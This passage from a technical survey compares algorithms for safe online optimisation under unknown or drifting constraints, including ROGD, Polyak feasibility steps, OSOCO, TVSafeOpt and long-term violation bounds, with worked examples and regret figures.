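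To find out which changes help, the learner also has to show people responses from slightly altered versions of the model. Chen and colleagues require these versions to satisfy the constraint as well. Their algorithm uses a lower confidence bound on the distance and a step limit, as LB-SGD does, and it has two new features:

- The original and the altered model generate their responses from the same random seed. The responses then differ only where the alteration matters, which removes much of the noise from the comparison.
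- Each comparison uses its own random alteration. Earlier methods tried a single random direction per step, which gives the right gradient on average but can be far off in any one step, so it can't certify that the step is safe.

With high probability, every version of the model that the algorithm uses during training meets the threshold. But the constraint applies to the average over responses, so a model that meets it can still produce a harmful response.

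The number of human judgements needed is of order 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. The paper points out that the first, leading term doesn't depend on d, but this term is the larger one only if ε is below 1/d⁵, which is 0.00001 for ten parameters. At ε = 0.1, the first term alone is 100 million. In a synthetic problem and a language-model task, the algorithm stayed within its constraints throughout training, while a penalty-based method repeatedly broke them but got closer to the best reward.

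### Changing losses with exact gradients

When the losses change from round to round, the learner can't spend thousands of measurements on each step. The online methods for curved constraints avoid this by assuming that the readings are exact. In Hutchinson and Alizadeh, in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback*, the learner sees the value and the gradient of the constraint at each action it plays. The constraint curves upward at a rate between μ and M in every direction, and the learner knows both numbers. The pessimistic set is the ball that the learner can certify from a value and a gradient, as in the earlier unit-disc example. The optimistic set has the same formula with μ in place of M:

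g(x_t) + ∇g(x_t)ᵀ(x − x_t) + (μ/2)‖x − x_t‖² ≤ 0.

Both are balls, so unlike the optimistic set for noisy linear constraints, this one is convex and the learner can project onto it.

In the unit-disc example, with the learner at (0.9, 0), M = 4 and μ = 1, the pessimistic set ends at 0.995 straight ahead and the optimistic set at 1.003. Sideways, the pessimistic set allows a move of 0.31, the optimistic set allows 0.62, and the true limit is 0.44. The gradient nearly determines where the boundary lies straight ahead, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about how the boundary curves.

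The algorithm, restrained online gradient descent (ROGD), keeps an optimistic action x̃_t alongside the action it plays. In each round it does the following.

1. It plays x_t and observes ∇f_t(x_t), g(x_t) and ∇g(x_t).
2. It moves the optimistic action against the loss gradient, x̃_t − s∇f_t(x_t), where s is the step size, and projects the result onto the optimistic set to get x̃_{t+1}.
3. It moves from x_t towards x̃_{t+1} as far as the pessimistic set allows and plays that point next.

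This resembles the shrinking step for linear constraints, except that the learner starts from its latest action instead of the original safe one. It can always cover at least a fraction 1/κ of the distance, where κ = M/μ. To see why, let v = x̃_{t+1} − x_t. At the point x_t + v/κ, the left-hand side of the pessimistic condition is

g(x_t) + (1/κ)·(∇g(x_t)ᵀv + (μ/2)‖v‖²).

The bracket is at most −g(x_t) by the optimistic condition, so the whole expression is at most (1 − 1/κ)g(x_t). This bound is not positive because x_t is safe.

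If the loss gradients have length at most G, each round adds at most sG to the distance between the two actions, and the move in step 3 then multiplies it by at most 1 − 1/κ. The distance therefore never exceeds (κ − 1)sG. With s = D/(G√T), where D bounds the distance between any two actions, the regret is at most

κDG√T.

The same analysis gives DG√T when the constraint is known, so not knowing it costs at most a factor of κ.

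ROGD needs a safe starting action. Unlike the methods for noisy linear constraints, it needs no slack, because the learner can use an exact gradient to find a direction into the feasible set even from the boundary.

### Several measurements instead of a gradient

In the multi-point version described earlier, the learner estimates gradients from exact readings at x_t and its d neighbours at distance h. Hutchinson and Alizadeh change ROGD in two ways so that all these points are safe.

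To allow for the error in its estimated gradient, the learner adds ½√d·M·h·D to the left-hand side of the pessimistic condition and subtracts the same amount from the left-hand side of the optimistic one. The neighbouring points where it measures must also be safe. Suppose that z is safe and that the learner knows a safe ball of radius r around the origin. The learner plays (1 − q)z instead of z, for some small q. By convexity, every point within qr of (1 − q)z is safe, so the learner can measure at any distance h ≤ qr.

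The first change requires some slack at the origin, and the second requires the safe ball, so this version needs more than a single safe point. With suitable choices of h, q and the step size, the regret is at most

2DG√(d(d/4 + κ − 1)T) + 1.

The regret here uses the average loss over the d + 1 points, all of which the learner plays. For d = 2 and κ = 4, the main term is 5.3DG√T, compared with 4DG√T for ROGD. As d grows, the bound approaches dDG√T.

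In simulations with two-dimensional quadratic constraints, the multi-point method had clearly higher regret than a similar method that knew the constraint. With exact gradients, ROGD had differed little from a learner with full information. Hutchinson and Alizadeh suggest that safety adds more regret when the learner gets less information about the constraint. Part of the difference may come from the cautious values of M and μ in these tests, where the learner assumed κ = 10 although the true constraint had κ = 1.

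### Polyak feasibility steps

Both of these methods require the constraint to curve upward everywhere, which rules out linear constraints and constraints with corners. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) requires only that the constraint be convex, so it may also be linear or the maximum of several convex functions. The learner sees the exact value g(x_t) and one subgradient v_t, the slope of a plane that touches the graph of g at x_t from below. Where g is smooth, v_t is the gradient.

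In each round, the learner takes a gradient step on the loss and then a correcting step on the constraint:

y_t = x_t − s∇f_t(x_t),

x_{t+1} = Π(y_t − ([g(x_t) + v_tᵀ(y_t − x_t) + ρ]₊/‖v_t‖²)·v_t).

Here [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, ρ is a small safety margin, and Π scales the point back if it lies outside a known ball of radius R that contains the safe set. The expression in brackets uses the measurement at x_t to estimate the constraint value at y_t, plus the margin. If it is positive, the learner moves against v_t just far enough to bring the estimate to zero. Otherwise, the learner makes no correction. The step is named after the optimisation theorist Boris Polyak, who introduced this choice of length.

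The correction projects y_t onto the half-space where the estimate is at most zero. Because g is convex, the estimate never exceeds g(x) + ρ, so the half-space contains every action with g(x) ≤ −ρ. The projection can't move the learner farther from any of these actions, so the standard regret proof for gradient descent still works.

Safety takes another argument, because the half-space also contains unsafe actions. Let L bound the length of the subgradients, and let c > 0 be a lower bound on their length at the points where g = −ε₀, for some depth ε₀ inside the safe set. Without the loss step, each correction would multiply the distance to the set {g ≤ −ρ} by at most √(1 − c²/L²). The loss step adds at most sG. The distance therefore never exceeds sG/ξ, where ξ = 1 − √(1 − c²/L²), if it is zero at the start. The constraint value is then at most

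L·sG/ξ − ρ,

and the learner chooses s and ρ so that this is zero:

s = ξε₀/(GL√T), ρ = ε₀/√T.

The starting action must satisfy g(x₁) ≤ −ρ, so the slack it needs shrinks as the horizon grows. Under these assumptions, g(x_t) ≤ 0 in every round, with certainty, and the regret is at most

(GLR²/(2ξε₀) + Gξε₀/(2L) + Gε₀/c)·√T.

The first term assumes the starting action is within R of the best one. Two points in a ball of radius R can be 2R apart, which would make that term four times as large.

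In the running example, with exact readings, a million rounds and ε₀ = 0.5, both s and ρ are 0.0005. Starting from 0, the learner climbs by 0.0005 per round for about 1,000 rounds and then stays at 0.4995. The climb adds about 250 to its regret, and the margin adds about 500. A learner that knew the constraint was linear could find *a* from a single exact reading, so nearly all of this regret comes from using only local information and from guarding against sudden changes in the loss.

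If the learner has no safe starting action, a version with half the step size satisfies the constraint after a number of rounds that grows like log T. With the constants from the paper's simulation and a horizon of T = 20,000, this takes about 30 rounds.

In that simulation, the learner followed random quadratic losses inside a square and never broke the constraint in 30 trials. But the losses as printed have gradients several times larger than the value of G used to set the step size, so the theorem doesn't cover these runs.

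*Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) tightens the analysis of the same algorithm. The new bound uses the lengths of the loss gradients the learner encountered instead of their largest possible length, and subtracts a term for the corrections. In two test problems it was 38% to 43% lower than the old bound, although the algorithm's actions, and hence its regret, were the same.

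Zhang also proposes a variant that sets its step size from the gradients seen so far, with regret of order √(Σ‖∇f_t(x_t)‖²). This can be much smaller than √T if most gradients are small. The full bound also includes the regret added by the margin, GρT/c, which is of order √T if ρ is proportional to 1/√T. In that case, small gradients improve only the rest of the bound.

### Choosing between the methods

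| | Log barrier | ROGD and its multi-point version | Polyak feasibility steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per step | Many values at nearby points, or values and gradients | One value and gradient, or d + 1 values | One value and subgradient |
| Constraint | Smooth, may be non-convex | Smooth and strongly convex | Convex, may have corners |
| Noise in the readings | Allowed | None | None |
| Computation per step | Averages and a gradient step | Projection onto part of a ball | A closed formula |
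| Losses | Fixed | Changing | Changing |
| Safety | With probability 1 − δ | With certainty | With certainty |
| Performance | Accuracy ε after d²/ε⁶ measurements (convex) | Regret κ√T, or about d√T | Regret √T |

Averaging readings doesn't easily make the online methods tolerate noise. In the running example, the Polyak method has a margin of 0.0005. With noise of 0.1, two low readings in a row can move the learner from 0.4995 past the limit. To reduce the error to the size of the margin, the learner would have to average 40,000 readings per step, so a million rounds would allow only 25 steps. The multi-point method is even more sensitive to noise because its measurement distance h is very small. A usable gradient would take on the order of T² readings, more than the run provides.

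*Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (2025) describes the same difficulty for two other families of methods, feedback linearization and sequential quadratic programming. Both need precise gradients to stay feasible, so they don't do so reliably when gradient estimates are noisy. The paper proposes a version of feedback linearization that works from function values and also handles equality constraints.

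None of the methods in the table handles both noisy readings and changing losses. Sridharan and Yoo's general theorem allows both, but only for a known class of constraint functions with a small eluder dimension. It is also unclear whether a learner without gradients needs all d + 1 measurements per round. Hutchinson and Alizadeh leave open whether one or two would be enough, and suggest that with so few the learner might have to accept a weaker guarantee, such as safety in expectation.

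## What zero violation costs compared with a small total violation

In every method so far, the learner avoids actions that it doesn't know are safe. If a designer can accept some violations, the learner can play those actions too and needs much less prior knowledge. Work on long-term constraints takes this approach and bounds the learner's total violation. The guarantee depends on how the violations are summed.

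### Ways to add up violations

In round t, v_t is the constraint value minus the limit, so a positive v_t means an unsafe action. In the signed sum, Σ v_t, safe rounds offset unsafe ones. The sum of positive parts, Σ max(v_t, 0), counts only unsafe rounds. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) adds a measure between the two called budget violation, which is the largest signed sum over any run of consecutive rounds.

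| v_t over 10,000 rounds | Unsafe rounds | Signed sum | Budget violation | Sum of positive parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 in turn | 5,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| −0.5 in the first half, +0.5 in the second | 5,000 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| +0.01 in every round | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Half the rounds can therefore be unsafe even when the signed total is zero. None of the three measures limits the number of unsafe rounds, and in the last row every round is unsafe although the total is small. Papers also use the same name for different measures. In *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sarkar and Sinha (2025) use "cumulative constraint violation" for the sum of positive parts, while Aggarwal uses it for the signed sum, with negative totals set to zero.

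The signed sum is also easier to check from noisy readings. Suppose a learner sits exactly at the limit for a million rounds and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. Its true violation is zero, and the signed sum of its readings will typically be within 200 of zero. But the positive readings alone add up to about 40,000, because the noise pushes about half the readings above the limit and the negative readings aren't counted to offset them.

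### The same learner without the pessimistic set

Sridharan and Yoo provide the cleanest comparison because they give the same two oracles to a learner that must be safe in every round and to one that only has to keep its total violation small. The second learner plays what the online-learning oracle picks from the optimistic set. It has no pessimistic set, so it needs no mapping into one.

Its violations are easy to bound. At any action in the optimistic set, the smallest plausible constraint value is at most zero, so the true value is at most Δ(x_t), the range of plausible values there. Adding up these ranges gives their Lemma 4.4. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most that of the online-learning oracle, and

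Σ f*(x_t) ≤ min over α of {αT + 20·Q·E(α)/α},

where f* is the true constraint function, Q bounds the regression oracle's total squared error and E(α) is the eluder dimension. (If the oracle picks actions at random, the realised regret also includes a term of order √(T log(1/δ)), which the lemma omits.) The lemma bounds the signed sum, but Δ is never negative, so the same proof covers the sum of positive parts.

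The expression on the right, multiplied by κ*, also appears in the regret bound for their safe learner. Both learners have to resolve the same uncertainty about the constraint, which adds to the safe learner's regret and to the optimistic learner's violation. With linear losses and a linear constraint with slack b, the optimistic learner has regret of order √T and total violation of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the safe learner has regret of order (d/b)√T.

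Besides the factor of one over the slack, per-round feasibility requires informative safe actions, and without them learning may be impossible. In the earlier example of two unrelated arms, a learner that had to certify arm 2 before trying it lost at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. If arm 2's constraint value can only be −0.5 or +0.5 and the noise is 0.1, a single pull almost certainly reveals which. An optimistic learner makes that pull and accumulates a violation of at most 0.5.

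### The running example from both sides

In the running example, if the margin is two standard errors and the data are free of error, a learner that always plays the certified limit stays below the best safe action by about 0.2/√t in round t. Over a million rounds, it violates nothing and earns about 400 less reward than the best safe action would. A learner that always plays the possibly safe limit is above the best safe action by the same amount each round, so it earns about 400 more reward and accumulates about 400 of violation.

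The optimistic learner violates the constraint in each of the million rounds. Its first action is 1, which puts the constraint value at twice the limit. After one reading the action drops to about 0.63, and by the last round the excess is 0.0002.

The symmetry disappears when the constraint rises slowly. Suppose the limit and the true slope are both 0.05 and the learner starts from x = 0. The slack is then 0.05, and the best safe action is 1. By the earlier lower bound, any learner that guarantees feasibility in every round has an expected regret of at least about 1,800 over a million rounds. The optimistic learner plays 1 in every round and has no regret and no violation.

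For other slopes, let m be the margin on a. The optimistic learner's action x satisfies (a − m)x ≤ b, so it exceeds the limit by at most mx. With error-free data, the learner's actions only get smaller over time, so after n plays m is at most 0.2/(x√n) and the excess is at most 0.2/√n. This bound doesn't depend on the slope or the slack. Over a million rounds, the total excess after the first round is at most about 400.

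### How much violation a learner without slack must accept

Aggarwal shows how steeply regret rises as a designer tightens the allowance for violations. The loss is −x, with x between 0 and 1, and the constraint is one of two:

- ρ(x − 1) ≤ 0, which makes every action safe and 1 the best.
- ρx ≤ 0, which makes 0 the only safe action.

The learner knows the slope ρ, but the two constraints differ by only ρ at every action, and the readings have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If a learner guarantees an expected total violation of at most B on all problems of this type, its worst-case expected regret is at least

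(T/4)·exp(−4B²/(σ²T)).

The proof sets ρ = 2B/T, so small that the learner can barely tell the two constraints apart within T rounds. In the second problem no action has a negative constraint value, so all three measures of total violation agree. The formula gives these values for a million rounds and noise of 0.1.

| Allowed total violation B | Regret is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 240,000 |
| 50 | 92,000 |
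| 100 | 4,600 |
| 200 | less than 1 |

Allowing a total violation of 100, only 0.0001 per round, lowers the unavoidable regret from about 250,000 to a few thousand. A learner that guarantees regret of at most 1,000 must incur a total violation of at least about 117 on some problem.

These are lower bounds, so they don't show that a learner can achieve them. Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, achieves regret of order √T with budget violation of order √(T log T), which matches the lower bound's dependence on T. It keeps a running balance of observed violations, resets the balance to zero when it turns negative, and puts more weight on the constraint as the balance grows. But the theorem's constants are large. With actions and gradients of size 1, its bound on budget violation is about 108,000 over a million rounds.

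### OSOCO against a method that allows violations

Hutchinson and colleagues compared OSOCO, which shrinks optimistic actions until they are certified, with SO-PGD and with drift-plus-penalty, an older method that raises the penalty on the constraint as violations accumulate. They ran 30 trials in which the actions were points in the unit disc and the losses were 3‖x − v_t‖², with v_t drawn at random from the square [−1, 0]². The constraint was −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8, with a noise parameter of 0.01.

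Drift-plus-penalty had the lowest regret but sizeable violations. OSOCO had the next lowest regret and never broke the fixed constraint. On average, it also stayed within a limit that varied randomly from round to round. Retuning drift-plus-penalty to keep its violations very small made its regret substantial. The retuning cut the weight on the losses by a factor of 100, which also shortened the method's steps against the loss by the same factor, so some of this regret may come from slow movement.

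The appendix gives the constraint vector as (−1, −1) in one place and (−1, 1) in another. Only the first makes the constraint a real test, because the losses on average pull the learner towards (−0.5, −0.5), where −x₁ − x₂ is 1.0, above the limit, while −x₁ + x₂ is 0, within it. With the first vector, the best safe action on average is (−0.4, −0.4), and ignoring the constraint would gain only 0.06 per round for a violation of 0.2.

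The experiment supports the ranking but doesn't reliably show how large the trade-off is. Drift-plus-penalty was designed for a learner that sees the whole constraint function after each round, while OSOCO uses one noisy value. OSOCO was also far more cautious than the noise required. With the listed parameters, the penalty adds 2.8 to its confidence radius and the noise adds only about 0.05.

### Current rates for total violation

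The best-known recent rates are for a different problem, in which an adversary picks a new convex constraint in every round after seeing the learner's action, and the learner then sees the whole function without noise. The comparison action must satisfy every constraint, and the total violation is the sum of the positive parts of the constraint values. For this problem, Sarkar and Sinha obtained regret and total violation both of order √t, up to logarithmic factors, at every round t and without knowing the horizon. In *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) studied a learner that takes a gradient step and then projects onto the actions that satisfy all the constraints revealed so far. They proved regret of order √T with total violation of order T^{1/3} in two dimensions. Later in 2026, Sarkar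 and Sinha proved that the same method has total violation of order √T in any fixed dimension, without the logarithmic factor. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) shows that the method's total violation reaches order T^{(d−1)/(2d)} on some problems in d dimensions. In two dimensions this is T^{1/4}, which rules out the constant total that the three had conjectured.

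T^{1/3} is not comparable with the rates for fixed constraints and noisy readings, because the difficulty here comes from changes in the constraint rather than from noise, as in OSOCO's setting. If the constraint never changed, a learner with this exact feedback would know all of it after one round and could break it only in that round.

The two difficulties are much harder to handle together. A constraint that shifts at random can produce the same readings as a fixed constraint with noise. Aggarwal uses this to prove that no algorithm can keep both the regret and the sum of positive parts sublinear when the noise distribution may vary between problems. For constraints drawn at random from one distribution, however, Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) prove in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* that expected regret of order √T and expected cumulative violation of order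 √T·log T are achievable, without assuming that any action has slack.

Constants and logarithms matter here too. Sarkar and Sinha's explicit violation bound from 2025 exceeds the largest possible violation until about four million rounds have passed.

### When each guarantee is appropriate

The most important consideration is whether later caution can undo the harm. Aggarwal gives the example of a battery that buffers an energy budget. Overspending drains the battery and underspending refills it, up to its capacity. A battery that starts full covers every withdrawal if and only if its capacity is at least the budget violation, so the designer can use a bound on budget violation as the battery size. A bound on the final signed sum would not be enough, because the battery could run out before the end.

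Giving the next patient a smaller dose does not undo the harm a toxic dose did to the previous one. If a single violation can do permanent damage, the constraint has to hold in every round, and the designer has to find a safe starting action with enough slack.

Some harms add up and cannot be reversed, such as a fine for every unit above a limit. The designer can then weigh the sum of positive parts against reward and compare the two learners directly. In the running example, the optimistic learner earns about 800 more than the cautious one and accumulates about 400 of violation, so it does better overall if a unit of violation is less bad than losing two units of reward. This assumes that harm is proportional to the excess. If large breaches are disproportionately harmful, the early rounds are the main concern, because the optimistic learner's violations are largest when it knows least.

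A fixed buffer does not solve this. If the designer gives the optimistic learner a limit of 0.49 instead of 0.5, the learner still exceeds the true limit for roughly the first 400 rounds. Over a million rounds, its regret is about 9,600, compared with 400 for the cautious learner.

If there is no safe starting action with slack, the designer may be able to run an optimistic learner first on a test rig that has the same constraint, where early violations do little harm. Once there is enough data to certify actions with some slack, a cautious learner can take over on the real system.

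## Constraints that change between rounds

The learner could use old readings to build the certified sets described so far because the constraint never changed. If the constraint can change between rounds, an old reading may describe one that no longer applies. What the learner can still guarantee depends on how much it can infer about the next constraint from earlier rounds.

### Constraints drawn at random in each round

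Suppose each round brings a new constraint A_t x ≤ b_t from a fixed distribution, independent of the past. The learner sees only the value g_t(x_t) = A_t x_t − b_t at its own action. Hutchinson and colleagues show that their algorithm OSOCO also handles this case. If A and b are the means of A_t and b_t, then

g_t(x_t) = Ax_t − b + [(A_t − A)x_t − (b_t − b)].

The bracketed term has mean zero because the draw does not depend on the action, and it is bounded if A_t and b_t are. The learner therefore gets noisy measurements of a fixed constraint, as before. The learner must know b, and the origin must satisfy the constraint with some slack on average.

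OSOCO then satisfies E[g_t(x_t)] ≤ 0 in every round. Its expected regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best fixed action that satisfies the mean constraint.

As with a fixed constraint, OSOCO gets the expected guarantee by lowering every limit by κ = b_min/T, where b_min is the smallest entry of b. With probability at least 1 − 2δ the confidence sets hold, and then a_iᵀx_t ≤ b_i − κ for each row a_i of A. Otherwise a_iᵀx_t is still at most SD, where S bounds the length of the rows and D the distance between actions. Hence

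E[a_iᵀx_t] ≤ b_i − κ + 2δSD,

and with δ = b_min/(2SDT) the last two terms cancel.

This tightening adds very little to the regret. The best action, scaled down by 1 − 1/T, satisfies the lowered limits, so the learner loses at most GD/T per round and GD in total, where G bounds the loss gradients. The smaller δ has a slightly larger effect, although it enters the confidence radius only through √log(1/δ). In the running example with a million rounds, κ is 0.0000005 and δ is about 0.00000006. The tightening adds 0.5 to the regret, and the noise term in the radius is roughly 50% larger than with δ = 0.05.

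A guarantee that the constraint holds in expectation is much weaker than one for the realised constraint. In the running example, suppose a_t is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so its mean is 1. The action x = 0.5 satisfies a_t·x ≤ 0.5 on average but violates it in half of all rounds, when a_t·x is 0.75. To be safe in every round, the learner would have to keep x at or below 1/3. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) note in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* that even the optimal strategy's total realised violation grows in proportion to T.

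Because this guarantee holds only in expectation, cautious runs can also offset unsafe ones. OSOCO's original settings can prevent this, since the same reduction then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action satisfies the mean constraint.

### Constraints that depend on a visible context

Some constraints change for a reason that the learner can observe. A power line can carry less on a hot day, for example, and the operator knows the temperature before choosing an action. The general algorithm of Sridharan and Yoo covers this case. The constraint on action x is f(x, c_t) ≤ 0, where c_t is the visible context and f is unknown but never changes. An adversary may choose the contexts.

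The learner recomputes its optimistic and pessimistic sets for each new context. Because f is fixed, the guarantee is as strong as it is without contexts. With high probability, every action satisfies the constraint for its round.

In the running example, let the constraint be a·c_t·x ≤ 0.5, with c_t equal to 1 or 2. At the start, the learner can only play x ≤ 0.125, because its initial actions must be safe under every context and every admissible a. Since a is the same in both contexts, readings from either one narrow its range. With enough data, the learner can play close to 0.5 when c_t = 1 and close to 0.25 when c_t = 2.

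Sridharan and Yoo compare the learner with the best fixed action that is safe in every round, which is 0.25 here. If the two contexts are equally common, a learner that adapts to the context earns about 0.375 per round, so its regret over a million rounds is about −125,000. When contexts differ this much, low regret is weak evidence that the learner is doing well.

An unfamiliar context can suddenly shrink the certified set. Suppose the slope is a₁ + a₂c_t and the context has been 0 for 100,000 rounds. The learner then knows a₁ accurately but has learned nothing about a₂, so it has to take small actions when c_t = 1 first appears. The regret bound still holds because each such round provides information about a₂. The eluder dimension limits how many such rounds can occur, even if an adversary picks the contexts.

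### The cost of slow drift

Wear and ageing change a constraint gradually, often without a visible signal. In the running example, suppose that a changes by at most ρ per round and stays near 1. The best safe action changes with a, so regret now compares the learner with the best safe action of each round.

The learner estimates a from its last W rounds, which it played close to 0.5, so two standard errors are again 0.4/√W. The readings are also out of date. Since a reading from j rounds ago, a may have moved by ρj, and the average of these errors over the window is up to about ρW/2. The learner therefore needs a margin on a of

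0.4/√W + ρW/2.

A longer window reduces the first term but increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (0.4/ρ)^{2/3},

and the margin is then about 0.81·ρ^{1/3}. Near a = 1, the learner falls short of the best safe action by about half the margin, so its regret per round is about 0.41·ρ^{1/3}.

| Largest change per round, ρ | Best window W | Regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
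| 0 | All rounds | 400 |
| 10^{−7} | 25,200 | 1,900 |
| 10^{−6} | 5,400 | 4,100 |
| 10^{−5} | 1,170 | 8,800 |

The figures assume that the estimate equals the current a. The regret is about a third higher while a falls steadily at the maximum rate, and about a third lower while a rises steadily. The last figure rises to about 17,000 if we widen the margin to hold in every round. This calculation treats the actions in each window as fixed and divides δ = 0.05 among a million rounds.

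For a fixed ρ, regret grows in proportion to T, because the learner can never use more than W readings. It grows more slowly than T only if ρ falls as the horizon gets longer. For example, if the value of a moves by a fixed total of V over the run, ρ is V/T on average and regret is of order V^{1/3}·T^{2/3}. The T^{2/3} rate comes from drift and noise rather than from the safety requirement, since a learner that is allowed to break the constraint can't track a any more accurately.

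The learner needs ρ, or an upper bound on it, as an input. Suppose this input is 10^{−6} but a rises by 10^{−5} per round. The learner then uses a window of 5,400 rounds and a margin of 0.008, but its estimate lags a by 0.027, so it exceeds the limit by about 2% in nearly every round while the rise lasts. A learner that treats a as fixed and keeps all its readings starts to break the constraint after about 1,900 rounds of such a rise.

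The bound on how much a constraint can change between rounds has to come from outside knowledge, such as how fast a part can wear. Past data cannot supply it, because a constraint that has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds may change in the next one, and the learner acts before it gets a reading.

### Published methods for drifting constraints

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove a guarantee of zero violation for convex constraints that drift. After each action, the learner sees the whole loss function f_t and the whole constraint function g_t, without noise. It knows that the constraint changes by at most ρ per round at every action. In the simplest version, it then plays

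the action that minimises f_{t−1}(x) subject to g_{t−1}(x) + ρ ≤ 0.

This action is safe because g_t(x) can exceed g_{t−1}(x) by at most ρ. The learner needs a safe starting action, and some action must have slack of at least G in every round. A more efficient version solves an almost unconstrained problem instead, minimising f + λg, and adjusts the penalty λ so that the constraint still holds in every round.

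Their bound on the regret against the best safe action of each round is of order √((V_f + V_g)T), where V_f is the total change in the losses and V_g = ρT. For the simplest version, a short argument gives a smaller bound when ρ is below G. If we move the best action of round t a fraction 2ρ/(G + ρ) of the way towards the action with slack G, it satisfies the tightened constraint. The regret in each round is therefore at most a multiple of ρ/G plus twice the change in the loss, and the total is of order V_f + V_g/G.

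In the running example with ρ = 10^{−5}, a learner with this exact feedback has a regret of at most about 15 over a million rounds, compared with 8,800 for the learner with noisy readings. Nearly all the regret from drift therefore arises because the learner must average over old data to reduce noise.

Constraint drift is harmless if the safe set only grows, because an action that was safe once remains safe. Hamoud and colleagues note that Hutchinson and Alizadeh concurrently proved zero violation for strongly convex constraints of this kind.

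*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) allows for noisy readings and a constraint that drifts over time. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, extends SafeOpt, an early method of safe Bayesian optimisation. Both methods model the constraint as a Gaussian process, which uses readings at nearby actions to estimate the constraint's value at every action, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. TVSafeOpt treats time as another coordinate, so older readings count for less.

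The algorithm also requires a known bound on how much the constraint can change in each step. It widens the previous confidence interval by this bound on both sides and intersects it with the interval from the updated model. It then certifies only actions whose worst plausible value would still be safe after another change of that size. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified action is safe at every time.

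The performance guarantee is much weaker. It applies only after the problem stops changing, and it compares the learner with actions the learner could have certified with a margin as large as the sum of all the drift bounds. With ρ = 10^{−5} and a million rounds, this margin would be 10, far larger than any slack in the running example.

The certified set can also become empty, and then TVSafeOpt stops. A system that must act every round would need a fallback, but the starting action may no longer be safe. In the paper's synthetic test, the safe region is a moving disc, and the starting action is outside it at steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt still treats that action as safe. If a starting action has a slack of 0.05 and its constraint value can change by up to 10^{−5} per round, its certificate expires after 5,000 rounds without a new reading.

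In a second test on a simulated gas compressor station, TVSafeOpt's certified sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe actions than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the true safe region, and TVSafeOpt's regret was 74.9% higher. Its sets still contained some unsafe actions, which the theorem would rule out with high probability if its assumptions held. Li and colleagues say that the drift bounds are hard to estimate in practice. They describe a version that does not use these bounds, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also needs a bound on the norm of the constraint function, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that no one can currently ensure that such a bound is valid in practice.

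Another approach is to watch for changes and restart. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) adapts SafeOpt to do this. When a test detects a change, the learner returns to a backup policy. Li and colleagues object that the test may not trigger reliably while the change is happening. In the running example with ρ = 10^{−5}, a moves by only 0.001 in 100 rounds, which is too little to detect reliably when the standard error from 100 readings is 0.02.

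The 2026 review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls the treatment of stale data the core question in research on time-varying problems. This question remains largely open for safe learners. Hamoud and colleagues bound the regret but need exact feedback, while Li and colleagues allow noise but do not bound the regret during drift. There seems to be no result that bounds the regret during drift when feedback is noisy.

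### Constraints chosen after the action

Now suppose that an adversary picks a_t anywhere between 0 and 2 after seeing x_t. Past readings are then useless. Whenever x_t is above 0.25, the adversary can choose a_t = 2, so that x_t violates the constraint. The learner can therefore only play x ≤ 0.25, the actions that are safe under every admissible constraint.

Regret can therefore grow linearly. An adversary can choose a_t = 1 until the learner first plays above 0.25, and a_t = 2 in that round. Against this adversary, per-round feasibility allows the learner to play above 0.25 with probability at most δ. Until it does, its readings are the same as if a_t were always 1, so it is just as unlikely to play above 0.25 when a_t is always 1. The best safe action in that case is 0.5, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner loses at least 0.25 in every round, or 250,000 over a million rounds.

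Hiding the action from the adversary hardly helps the learner. The adversary can set a_t = 2 in one round picked at random and a_t = 1 in all the others. If the learner would play above 0.25 in K rounds on average when a_t is always 1, it violates the constraint in the chosen round with probability K/T, so K can be at most δT.

The method of Hamoud and colleagues also plays only actions that are safe under every admissible constraint. It achieves low regret because the drift bound leaves few constraints admissible in the next round. Without such a bound, low regret can be impossible even when a small total violation is allowed. In 2009, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved that no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation sublinear if the comparison action has to satisfy the constraints only on average.

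### Adversarial losses with random costs

An adversary does much less harm if it controls only the losses. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for reinforcement learning in episodes of L steps. The adversary picks the losses for each episode, while the costs come from a fixed, unknown distribution. The learner must choose a policy whose expected total cost is at most τ, and it sees losses and costs only for the states and actions it visits.

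The learner knows a safe starting policy and its expected cost c₀, which is below τ. In each episode, the algorithm S-OPS picks a promising policy from an optimistic set and computes an upper bound w on its expected cost. If w is above τ, the learner follows the starting policy for the whole episode with probability

λ = (w − τ)/(w − c₀)

and the promising policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most λc₀ + (1 − λ)w = τ. With τ = 10, c₀ = 8 and w = 16, for example, the learner follows the promising policy in a quarter of such episodes.

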